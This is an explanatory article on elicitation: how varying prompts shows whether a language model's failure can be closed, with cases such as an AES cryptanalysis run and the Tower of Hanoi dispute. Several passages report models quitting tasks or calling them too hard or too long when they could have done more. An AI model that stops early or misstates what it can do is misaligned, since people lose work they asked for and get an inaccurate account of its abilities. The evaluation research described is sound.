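# Using variation across prompts to tell whether a language model's failure can be closed

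## What is the variance test, and what do "closable" and "fixed" mean?

The variance test is an informal way to find out why a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, has failed at a task. The tester gives the model the same task under several different prompts, which are the texts it is given to continue or answer, and compares how often it succeeds with each. If the success rates differ widely, the tester concludes that the model can do the task and that the first prompt caused the failure. If the rates are low for every prompt, the tester concludes that the model cannot do the task. The answer affects what to do next, since rewriting a prompt takes minutes, while retraining or replacing a model takes much more work.

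The question came up in a July 2026 case in which researchers at Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES. AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher (an encryption method in which both parties hold the same key), and the weakened version scrambles its input in seven rounds instead of the full ten. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a researcher first built a scaffold, meaning software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, so that the model could pose hypotheses and test them. The early runs found nothing and ended with the model saying that progress was too hard. In one message, it called the cipher with five or six rounds "just genuinely hard".

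The researcher then typed that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model rewrote its own scaffold, adding an instruction to search for new ideas, and then found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher asked why it should not try seven, and sent only three more substantive messages. One repeated that the aim was to find new attacks, one rejected the model's proposal to switch to a different cipher, and one ruled out "low hanging fruit". The central idea came after about three days, followed by a few more days of refinement. By then the model had produced a billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), at a cost of roughly $100,000. The finished attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, depending on how running time is measured. It is still completely impractical, and two researchers needed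 nearly a month to become confident that it is correct.

Willison's blog note *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the main human contribution as encouragement not to give up. That fits the tone of the messages, but they also contained instructions that kept the target the same and ruled out a class of easy answers. Anthropic reports no equally long run without the messages, so nobody can say how much the encouragement contributed. The messages changed the prompt's wording, led to a different scaffold, and kept the work going after earlier runs had stopped, which added a great deal of computing time. A script that typed "continue" for a week might or might not have found the same attack. The case does show that the first failures were poor evidence of what the model could do.

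### Prompts, defaults and limits

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one of these tokens, usually at random in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this sampling, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a model has a success rate on each prompt rather than a simple pass or fail. Sampling variance is the variation in results when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Between-prompt variance is the variation in true success rates from one prompt to another, and only this kind is relevant to the test.

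A prompt push is a change to the prompt meant to move the model off its usual response without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Worked examples, a request to reason step by step and the encouragement in the AES case are all prompt pushes. The push set is all the pushes that someone tries on a failure. The model's default is what it does when nothing in the prompt pushes it otherwise. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and it may go beyond prompts to tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and sometimes further training.

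It would be natural to define a limit as a failure that nothing can remove. No experiment could ever establish one, however, because nobody can try everything. The definition needs a stated set of means and a budget. Let S be the set of means, B the budget in money, tokens or attempts, and t the success rate that counts as doing the task. Write p(m) for the model's true success rate on fresh test items under some means m. Then:

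- a failure is closable, relative to S, B and t, if at least one m in S that costs no more than B gives p(m) ≥ t;
- a failure is fixed, relative to S, B and t, if no such m exists.

A limit is a fixed failure in this sense, where "fixed" means immovable, not repaired. Fresh items are required because someone who tries forty prompts on the same twenty questions and keeps the best will have selected partly for luck. A chosen prompt's held-out score is its score on runs and items that were not used to choose it.

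Adding means or money can turn a fixed failure into a closable one but never the reverse, so "fixed" is always provisional. For example, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that researchers discovered only several months after the broad deployment of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that it did better on hard tasks when asked to write out its reasoning. Before that discovery, a tester could have recorded a failure as fixed relative to every means then known, and a later tester could have closed it without changing the model's weights.

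Whether a failure is closable depends just as much on the budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a compute limit. The probability is effectively zero in one region and high enough to call the model reliable in another, with a frontier between them where results vary a great deal. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A single run will almost always fail, but a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. Whether that failure is closable depends on whether the budget covers a thousand attempts and whether anyone can recognise the right answer. Likewise, the AES failure was fixed relative to the first short runs, but closable relative to a handful of messages, a revised scaffold and a billion tokens.

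### The rule and where it comes from

The variance test consists of trying a task under several substantially different prompts. If the success rate varies widely between them, the failure counts as a default that can be closed, and if it stays low throughout, the failure counts as a limit.

Part of this idea goes back at least to Bowman, who wrote in 2023 that a model's failure in some setting is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill. Models often fail at a task but succeed after a slight rewording, and a suitable prompt, once found, often works consistently on other instances of the task. Bowman's clearest example is the instruction to "think step by step", which let models do well on entire categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that they would otherwise fail. He also cautioned that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorised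 that example. Some failures that persist under good-faith attempts, such as those with negation, seemed to him to be real weaknesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies similar caution to single test items. A failed item may reflect an unstable run, ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer, so the failure alone does not establish its cause.

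Bowman warns against inferring inability from one failed prompt. The variance test goes further by using the spread across prompts to show when that inference is safe. *Capability Elicitation*, a practitioner's guide from April 2026, gives this rule twice, with different numbers. Its diagnostic sequence uses five to ten prompting strategies and treats high variance as a sign that the prompts are at fault, but gives no figure for "high". Its later advice for production systems uses only three to five strategies and takes variation of more than 20% to mean "elicitation headroom", or room for improvement.

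The guide gives no evidence for the threshold or for either number of strategies. It does not specify whether the 20% means percentage points or relative gain. A rise from 50% to 60% correct is ten percentage points but a relative gain of 20%, while a rise from 2% to 3% is one point but a relative gain of 50%. The guide also omits how many runs each prompt should get, and with few runs chance alone can produce a spread of that size. The research it cites shows that prompts can raise scores substantially. For instance, eight worked examples of step-by-step reasoning brought PaLM 540B, a Google model, to the best accuracy then known on a mathematics benchmark. But this research does not show that the spread over five prompts predicts whether a given failure will close, and no study seems to have tested this prediction directly.

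The guide also recommends trying easier versions of the task and checking whether other models of similar size succeed, so it doesn't rely only on the spread. It recommends inferring a real boundary only when nothing works across several models and strategies. Used alone, the variance test can misclassify a closable failure as fixed (a false negative) or a fixed failure as closable (a false positive).

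The guide also separates three situations that look alike. A model cannot do a task when it lacks the knowledge or skill, as with a question about events after its training data ends. It does not do the task when it has the ability but the prompt fails to bring it out. It declines when safety training blocks an answer it could otherwise give. The early AES runs show how hard these are to tell apart from the output. Anthropic writes that Claude "would not engage with the problem", which sounds like declining, but no safety rule was involved and a few messages got it to start work. A model that could not improve the attack might have produced the same sentences, and they would have been accurate.

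### Competence and performance

The rule builds on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what speakers know of their language, and performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines and asked when their strange failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are only superficial.

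One might object that talk of knowledge already assumes a human-like mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard when conditions are ideal. They then describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide a competence:

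- The task may demand something besides the skill in question.
- The model may get too little computation at run time.
- One mechanism inside the network may interfere with another that would have solved the problem, as when memorised answers get in the way of a general method for addition.

Changing the prompt can reduce task demands. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models on verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no context. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe an obstacle in the input itself. Models have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as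 three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the individual letters. They compare this to a problem of perception, and argue that an isolated failure seldom rules out a capacity when another explanation is equally good.

It is not always obvious which demands count as auxiliary. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter-string analogies when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. Both sides accept that scores dropped, but they disagree about whether counting is part of the ability under test, and testing more prompts will not settle that disagreement.

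Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People stumble over sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" because their working memory is limited, and with more time they often recover. Language models, he argues, have no such gap between what they know and what they do, so when they fail "it is their competence that is at fault". As an illustration, he gave GPT-3.5 a similar sentence, which it misread. He then asked it to think a bit longer and answer again, and it misread the sentence again. Katzir (2026) still lists competence and performance among his architectural considerations about these models.

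Katzir's illustration is itself a small variance test, in which asking one model, GPT-3.5, to think longer about one sentence made no difference to the result. He presents such exchanges only to illustrate a general claim, and they would be weak evidence for it. The request also did not make GPT-3.5 do much more work, since its second reply was another short paragraph that did not try to analyze the sentence. Later systems are a stronger challenge to the claim that extra time and resources don't help. Millière and Rathkopf point to models trained to reason at length before answering, whose scores on hard mathematics and science problems rise when they may write more "thinking" tokens. A defender of Katzir could answer that a model which needs the extra tokens lacks the competence without them. That makes competence relative to a computing budget, as "closable" and "fixed" already are.

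Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, question whether asking a model about language is a good way to test what it knows. To test whether a model has learned verb agreement, for example, one can ask it which word should follow "The keys to the cabinet", or directly compare the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are". In four experiments on six models, the direct comparison generally did as well as the questions or better. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and they propose string probabilities and answers to prompts as a possible basis for a competence–performance distinction in language models. They cite Katzir's use of ChatGPT as an example of a large theoretical claim based on prompting, though they could not test ChatGPT itself because OpenAI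 did not release the necessary probabilities. Their result matters for the variance test because ten rewordings of one question may all still require the model to answer a question about language, in addition to having the knowledge being tested.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

One can run the test without deciding whether the model is competent, since "closable" and "fixed" describe only what happens when stated means are used. A tester who says that the model could do the task all along is making a further claim. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) examine what would make such a claim true. They treat prompts, sampling settings and scaffolds as background conditions, like the lighting in which someone inspects a vase. They attribute to most practitioners the view that a model can do a task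 if there are some background conditions in which it does the task reliably. This view has the same form as the definition of a closable failure.

Harding and Sharadin think the view counts too many things as abilities. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but nobody would count it as addition. They therefore also require that, under some set of background conditions, the model's output reliably succeeds when it is best explained as directed at the task. Roughly, the model must succeed when it "tries", a word they use without assuming that the model has intentions. One behavioural check for trying is whether the answer changes when 23 is changed to 24 but stays the same when the question is rephrased. A tester then judges the ability by the success rate among the outputs that pass the check.

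This changes how to read both outcomes of the variance test. Large variation in success across prompts is weak evidence if the winning prompt supplied the answer or if its success disappears after a trivial rewording, and so is consistent failure if the outputs were never attempts. On this account, a tester would have discarded the first AES messages, in which the model declared the problem too hard, and drawn no conclusion from them about its ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the check has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be no harmless rephrasing to compare.

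The account also has trouble with models that decline requests. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training on people's preferences between answers, to make a model less likely to produce harmful text. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model tries, and leaves unchanged how well it does when it tries. But if the training worked so perfectly that no prompt could ever draw out an attempt, it would seem odd to insist that the model still had the ability, even if an attempt would succeed. They suggest repairing the account by asking which actions are practically available to the model, meaning those with a fair probability of occurring. The relative definitions are simpler to apply here. The failure is fixed relative to any set of means that contains only prompts, and it may well be closable once the set includes further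 training, which Harding and Sharadin note easily undoes this kind of safety training in practice.

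## What does each kind of prompt push test?

Each prompt push removes some obstacle between the model and the right answer, so its result is evidence about that obstacle, not about ability in general. Pushes differ in how much help they give. If the model succeeds after a push that gives almost no help, such as a rephrased question, that is good evidence that it already had the ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks it. Failure is strong evidence of a missing ability when the push gives away most of the solution, though a success then shows little about what the model could do without help. The usual pushes, ordered from least help to most, are rewording, encouragement, a change of role, instructions to work in steps, worked examples, hints and tools.

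### Pushes that say nothing about the solution

Rewording and reformatting test whether the model fails because of how the question is posed, such as an ambiguous phrase or an answer format that the model handles badly. The new version adds no information about the solution, so if the model now succeeds on fresh items, the old wording or format caused the failure. If the model still fails, that rules out only the obstacles that the new version removed.

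The tester also has to check that the task has stayed the same. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) cites work by McCoy and colleagues on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Models did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with other shifts. If a tester rewrote an item and also changed its shift from 5 to 13, the large gain would show only that the model does better with a common shift.

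Encouragement, or a plain demand for effort, is meant for models that stop early or never start. If it works, the model had been doing less than it could. It usually also makes the model write more, so some of the gain may come from extra computation, as it may have in the AES case. If the score doesn't change, the model may have been trying all along, or it may have gone from not trying to trying and failing. Counting attempts separately from correct answers helps distinguish these cases. A push that raises attempts from 10% to 90% has removed an obstacle even if every attempt is wrong.

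Changing the role or framing changes the kind of text that the prompt resembles. A language model continues a text as similar texts in its training data continue, so the apparent author and setting affect what comes next. Holtzman and Tan give the early example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which produced summaries when "TL;DR" followed a passage. People on the internet write that abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" just before a summary, so the cue made a summary the likely continuation without teaching the model anything about summarising. Calling the model an "expert" likewise adds no knowledge that it lacks. A success therefore shows that the model already had the ability and the original prompt did not elicit it, while a failure may only mean that the tester chose the wrong role.

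### Pushes that supply a method, content or machinery

An instruction to work in steps, or at greater length, gives the model more computation before it answers, because every token it writes becomes input for the next one. A success shows that the model can do the task with a larger token budget. A failure can mean that the extra text didn't help, as when GPT-3.5 misread Katzir's sentence a second time, or that the instruction was redundant. Holtzman and Tan trace the training of models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length by default, back to the "think step by step" prompt. Such a model may gain nothing from the instruction, so a lack of improvement is little evidence about its ability.

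Software can also enforce the steps. In one method from *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, each prompt contains only the current state and asks for a single move and the resulting state. The model does not have to keep track of the history, so a success does not show that it could.

Worked examples can clarify which task and format the tester wants, but they can also teach the model something new. Suppose a prompt swaps the labels of a classification task, so that "positive" means "negative". No model could guess the swap, but it may learn it from a few examples. Success would show that the model can learn from its prompt, not that it already knew the answer. A failure may mean that the tester picked poor examples.

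A hint contains part of the solution. Suppose a problem has two steps, and the model finds the first in 1% of runs and completes the second in 90% of the runs where it has the first. Without help, it solves the problem in about 0.9% of runs. If the prompt states the first step, the rate rises to 90%, but the model is no better at finding that step itself. A tester can check whether someone who could not solve the problem could have written the hint. "Look for a symmetry" may pass this check if the tester gives the same advice on every item, while "substitute x = 2y" does not. Failure after a strong hint is more informative than success, because it rules out ignorance of that step as the only obstacle.

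Tools, which go beyond prompts, do work such as exact arithmetic or record-keeping for the network. A success shows that the model can choose and operate the tool, and that the two together can do the task. That is enough for someone who wants the task done, but it doesn't show what the model can do unaided. If the model fails, a better scaffold might still have helped.

### Which questions do worked examples make solvable?

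*Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (Cui and Sachan, 2025) looks at individual questions, whereas most studies of prompts report average scores. In educational psychology, the "zone of proximal development" is the set of problems that a learner can solve with help but not alone. Cui and Sachan tested eight Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on two datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and EZStance tests whether a model can tell if a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards something. For each model, they sorted the questions into those it solved without examples, those it solved only with examples, and those it did not solve even with examples.

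The sorting depends on the choice of examples, so Cui and Sachan searched for the best ones. For each question, they gathered a pool of solved items, most of them similar to the question and some deliberately dissimilar. They added examples one at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. With these examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct became competitive with the two 70-billion-parameter models on GSM8K. KATE, an existing method that picks examples by similarity, fell about 20% short of these examples on average over the two datasets.

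Examples also did harm. With KATE, some models failed questions that they had solved without examples, losing up to 14% accuracy on GSM8K and 18% on EZStance. For Llama-3-70B, the losses outweighed the gains. When two prompts give the same average score, the model may therefore be answering different questions correctly under each, which a tester could see by comparing the results item by item.

The models agreed much more about the easy questions than about the hard ones. Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models as the number of questions that the two models' groups shared, divided by the size of the smaller group. On GSM8K, the average overlap was 0.84 for questions solved without help, 0.58 for questions solved only with examples, and 0.42 for questions that stayed unsolved. On EZStance, the averages were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.53. Whether a failure resists examples depends on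 the model as well as on the question. It is also partly predictable from the question alone, since a statistical model given the question's text but not the examples correctly predicted success or failure 77.9% of the time on GSM8K and 72.8% on EZStance.

These results need some caution because the search for examples used the correct answers, which someone with a new problem would not have. Every question also got its own examples, so there are no held-out scores. The problem is worse on EZStance, which has only three possible answers. Examples chosen because they make "against" more probable may produce that answer without helping the model understand the text any better. Cui and Sachan call their count of failed questions that examples can correct a lower bound, because better examples may exist, but the count could equally be too high as a measure of what the models understand.

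### Why a push needs a neutral control

Any push that adds text also makes the prompt longer and moves the question to a different place in it. To measure the effect of the words themselves, the tester needs a control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length in the same place. Suppose the original prompt succeeds 40% of the time, a paragraph of encouragement raises this to 52%, and a paragraph about the weather raises it to 50%. Then only two of the twelve points are due to the content of the encouragement. The tester also needs to keep the original prompt in the comparison, because irrelevant text can lower scores. If the weather paragraph lowered the rate to 30% and the encouragement left it at 40%, the encouragement would beat the control by ten points without improving on the original prompt.

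*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) provides some evidence about which additions help. Gong and Wen studied the logs of prompt optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt in search of a higher score. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from one optimiser, DSPy. They had GPT-4o rate each prompt on features such as redundant text and motivational framing, and they separately searched for particular phrases the optimiser had inserted. They then compared edits that increased a feature with edits that did not, weighting the pairs so that both groups started from similar prompts.

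Four associations survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

- More redundant or irrelevant text went with accuracy changes 6.0 percentage points worse on sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words.
- More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning went with changes 6.2 points better on sequential tasks.
- New directives such as "make sure to" or "do not" went with changes 10.3 points worse on mathematics.
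- New demands to be brief or simple went with changes 8.3 points worse on logic.

Motivational framing was associated with scores 6.1 points higher on sequential tasks and 5.9 points lower on mathematics, but neither difference remained significant after the correction. Added examples tended to accompany better results on mathematics and worse results on sequential tasks, a pattern Gong and Wen treat as exploratory. On sequential tasks, prompts with more words were associated with better results, but redundant text was associated with worse ones. Length and irrelevance can evidently have opposite effects, which is a good reason to match the length of the control text.

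These results don't establish that the edits caused the changes, because optimisers usually alter several features at once and may insert directives in response to a prompt's poor performance. The loss on mathematics came largely from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 points on GSM8K. The study is more useful as a list of pushes worth testing, though the same push may help on one task and hurt on another.

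### Why a default can lie below ability

One reason is that models imitate people, and people avoid tedious work. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) recalls that older models asked to count from zero to a hundred would count to ten, then write an ellipsis and "99, 100". Early coding agents asked to review every file in a project would check a few and give up. The models could count and read files, but a shortcut was the more likely continuation.

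Models may also misjudge their own abilities. Goedecke argues that models now try too little in mathematics and science because their training data contains few examples of models making discoveries. Pfau's *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies* describes models overestimating their abilities. Nearly everyone who writes text has human memory, good eyesight and reliable control of tools, so a model trained on that text behaves as if it had them too. It may then insist on a false description of an image. Pfau expects training to correct such errors one domain at a time, and considers silly failures very weak evidence against the models' basic design.

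Both arguments rest on examples, not experiments, and Goedecke notes that "belief" here does not mean what it means for a person. The two also call for different pushes, because telling a model that it is more capable than it believes should help in Goedecke's cases but could make Pfau's worse.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, adds habits besides refusals, such as preferring one way of working. Goedecke says newer models will count to a hundred, and guesses that developers added long manual tasks to the training data. Newer models also have a strong habit of writing code for such tasks, and he found it hard to get GPT-5.6 Sol to do them by hand. When a prompt fails to break a trained habit, we learn how strong the habit is, but we may learn nothing about whether the model can do the task.

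### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 there was a public argument about whether models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or would not write out the solution. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The method is short, but the solution for n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

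Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 runs at each puzzle size. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell almost to zero. Near that point the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' reasoning has a basic limit.

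*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the models could produce the solution but deliberately cut it short. In an informal replication, one output stopped "to avoid making this too long". At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about twelve disks, so lack of space cannot explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models misjudged how much space they had. He then asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures.

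The programs are good evidence that the models knew the method, or at least a standard program for it. Shojaee and colleagues note that such programs probably appear in the training data. Writing one does not show that a model can carry out the method, because the computer that runs the program makes all the moves. They also report that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. If the simulator found an illegal move there, the model had made an error rather than just stopped early. They also put the full algorithm into the prompt, which is about as strong a hint as anyone could give, and the collapse still came at roughly the same puzzle size.

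Two replications shortened what the model had to write at once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. Over ten trials per size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards and often looped through legal moves. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make single moves through a tool that blocked illegal ones and returned the new position. The models collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution, and they also looped. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once. Working move by move may also make the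 task harder, since the model has to work out its place in the plan from each new position.

The dispute also covered a river-crossing puzzle. Some of the original items had no solution, so a model scores zero on them whatever the prompt. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested solvable versions with a larger boat and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 100 pairs of travellers.

None of these experiments measured how often models gave up. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) did so for six models on puzzles of up to twelve disks, using a panel of language models to separate answers that claimed the task was too long from answers that were wrong. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of the original study. The share was 41.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 19.7% for o4 Mini, 10.7% for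 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lawsen's explanation therefore fits some models much better than others. The replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a weaker reply to him, because the closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever gave up.

A model that gives up might have failed even if it had tried. Goedecke used a small Qwen model whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and it attempted the eight-disk puzzle but went wrong about halfway through. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on successful solutions that didn't mention running out of space, and it then gave up less than half as often. Accuracy rose more than it did after training on all correct solutions, which suggests that the model could have solved some of the puzzles it had abandoned. But some of the training solutions came from stronger models, so the training may also have made the model better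 at solving the puzzle.

Changing the prompt fixed only part of the failure. Models that had failed at eight disks succeeded at fifteen when they could answer with a program. But putting the algorithm in the prompt, shortening the outputs or adding a tool that tracked the disks did not get models to write out hundreds of correct moves, at least not the 2025 models in these tests. It is still unclear how many of the abandoned attempts would have succeeded.

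Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the part that stayed put. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up over a long repetitive task until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

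accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)).

With r = 0.0001, this gives 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so plotting accuracy against the number of disks makes a steady build-up of small errors look like a sudden collapse. The formula fitted most of the eight repetitive tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tested well, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, but it failed completely on one.

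Both parameters depend on the prompt, and Raju and Netrapalli show that some prompts reduce the error rate. Under the formula, however, a prompt that cut the noise rate to a quarter would only double the length the model can manage, which is enough for one more disk. A tester who tried such a prompt at eight, ten and twelve disks could easily record no effect.

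## How is a real effect of prompts told apart from chance?

A tester can only estimate a prompt's true success rate from a limited number of runs. Two prompts with the same true rate will usually give different counts, so the measured rates vary even when the choice of prompt makes no difference. The variance test therefore uses the variation that remains after the tester subtracts the amount expected from chance.

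### Splitting the variance

Suppose that a tester tries every item with every prompt, several times each. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For item i and prompt j, write:

- pᵢⱼ for the true success rate, the share of runs that would succeed over endless repetition;
- aᵢ for the average of pᵢⱼ over all prompts, which measures how easy the item is;
- bⱼ for the average of pᵢⱼ over all items, which measures how good the prompt is overall;
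- m for the average over all items and prompts.

Repeated runs of one item with one prompt differ only by chance, and a result that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Grouping the runs by item and prompt gives

Var(Y) = Var(pᵢⱼ) + average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ).

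Grouping the rates pᵢⱼ by item then splits the first term again. With Varⱼ for the variance across prompts while the item stays the same, the result is

Var(Y) = Var(aᵢ) + average over items of Varⱼ(pᵢⱼ) + average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ).

The three terms are item difficulty, the effect of prompts, and run-to-run noise. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) derive the same split in *Brittlebench*, a large study of how sensitive models are to their prompts.

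The prompt term itself has two parts. Each rate is the sum of the overall average, a correction for the item, a correction for the prompt, and a remainder cᵢⱼ:

pᵢⱼ = m + (aᵢ − m) + (bⱼ − m) + cᵢⱼ.

The remainders average to zero for every item and every prompt, so the prompt term equals Var(bⱼ) + Var(cᵢⱼ). Var(bⱼ) measures how much prompts differ in their overall effect across items. Var(cᵢⱼ), the interaction, measures how much prompts help some items and hurt others.

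Average scores show only Var(bⱼ). Suppose a model solves every item half the time with a plain prompt, and a push raises the rate to 90% on half the items and lowers it to 10% on the rest. Both prompts average 50%, so a tester who compares averages will think the push does nothing. The total variance is 0.25, made up of 0.04 from item difficulty, 0.04 from the prompt effect and 0.17 from noise. The prompt effect is entirely interaction, because the two averages are equal. Yet the push may well be able to close half of the failures. The retrieved examples in Cui and Sachan's study had a similarly mixed effect, which is why testers should compare prompts item by item.

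Using the same items for every prompt also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard item then lowers every prompt's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At about 50% accuracy, two models tested on separate samples of that size must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing them on the same problems reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang counts prompt formatting as a possible source of noise because his aim is to rank models, whereas the variance test is meant to measure that variation.

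### Why each prompt needs more than one run

A single run per item and prompt can't separate the interaction between them from noise. If an item succeeds with one prompt and fails with another, the prompt may have changed the success rate, or two runs of the same prompt might have differed just as much. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs per combination for this reason, though two would be the minimum. If p is a combination's success rate, half the squared difference between two of its runs equals p(1 − p) on average, so a tester can estimate the noise by averaging half the squared difference over all combinations.

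Chance can still look like a prompt effect at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt then always gives the same answer. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy at this setting. Even perfectly repeatable runs would only hide the uncertainty, because a stray space can change an early token and with it the rest of the answer, much as a second random run would. The tester would then record a chance difference as an effect of the prompt.

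### Two failures and five pushes

In an invented example, a tester studies two failures, each on a single task, and tries five pushes on each, with 40 runs per push. The pushes succeed 4, 6, 4, 28 and 18 times on failure A, and 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 times on failure B.

The rates for A are 10%, 15%, 10%, 70% and 45%, with a mean of 30%. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.285, and dividing by four (one less than the number of pushes) gives an observed variance of 0.071. Some of this is chance. A rate p measured over n runs has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, which averages about 0.004 over the five pushes. Therefore

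between-prompt variance ≈ 0.071 − 0.004 = 0.067,

and the between-prompt standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.26. If the tester shuffled the 60 successes at random among the 200 runs, a spread this large would turn up less than once in a million shuffles.

For B, the observed variance is 0.0004, while sampling alone would produce about 0.0007. The difference is negative, so the best estimate of the between-prompt variance is zero. If six successes were distributed by chance among five equally good prompts, the counts would be at least this uneven about 88% of the time. The prompts may still differ, since a prompt with a true success rate of 1% and another with a true rate of 6% could easily produce counts like these. A failure with success rates this low needs a separate argument about what the zeros and near-zeros imply.

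The large spread also doesn't determine whether A is closable. The fourth push probably closes the failure if doing the task means succeeding at least half the time, but none of the five does if it means succeeding 90% of the time. The between-prompt standard deviation is 0.26 in both cases, because it measures how much the choice of prompt matters, regardless of the success rate required.

### Why variance is a poor summary near zero

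Variance works especially badly for the failures that the test is meant to diagnose, those with success rates near zero, because the variance must be low when the mean is low. For a set of success rates p with mean m, the variance is the average of p², minus m². Every rate lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p, and the variance is at most m − m², or m(1 − m).

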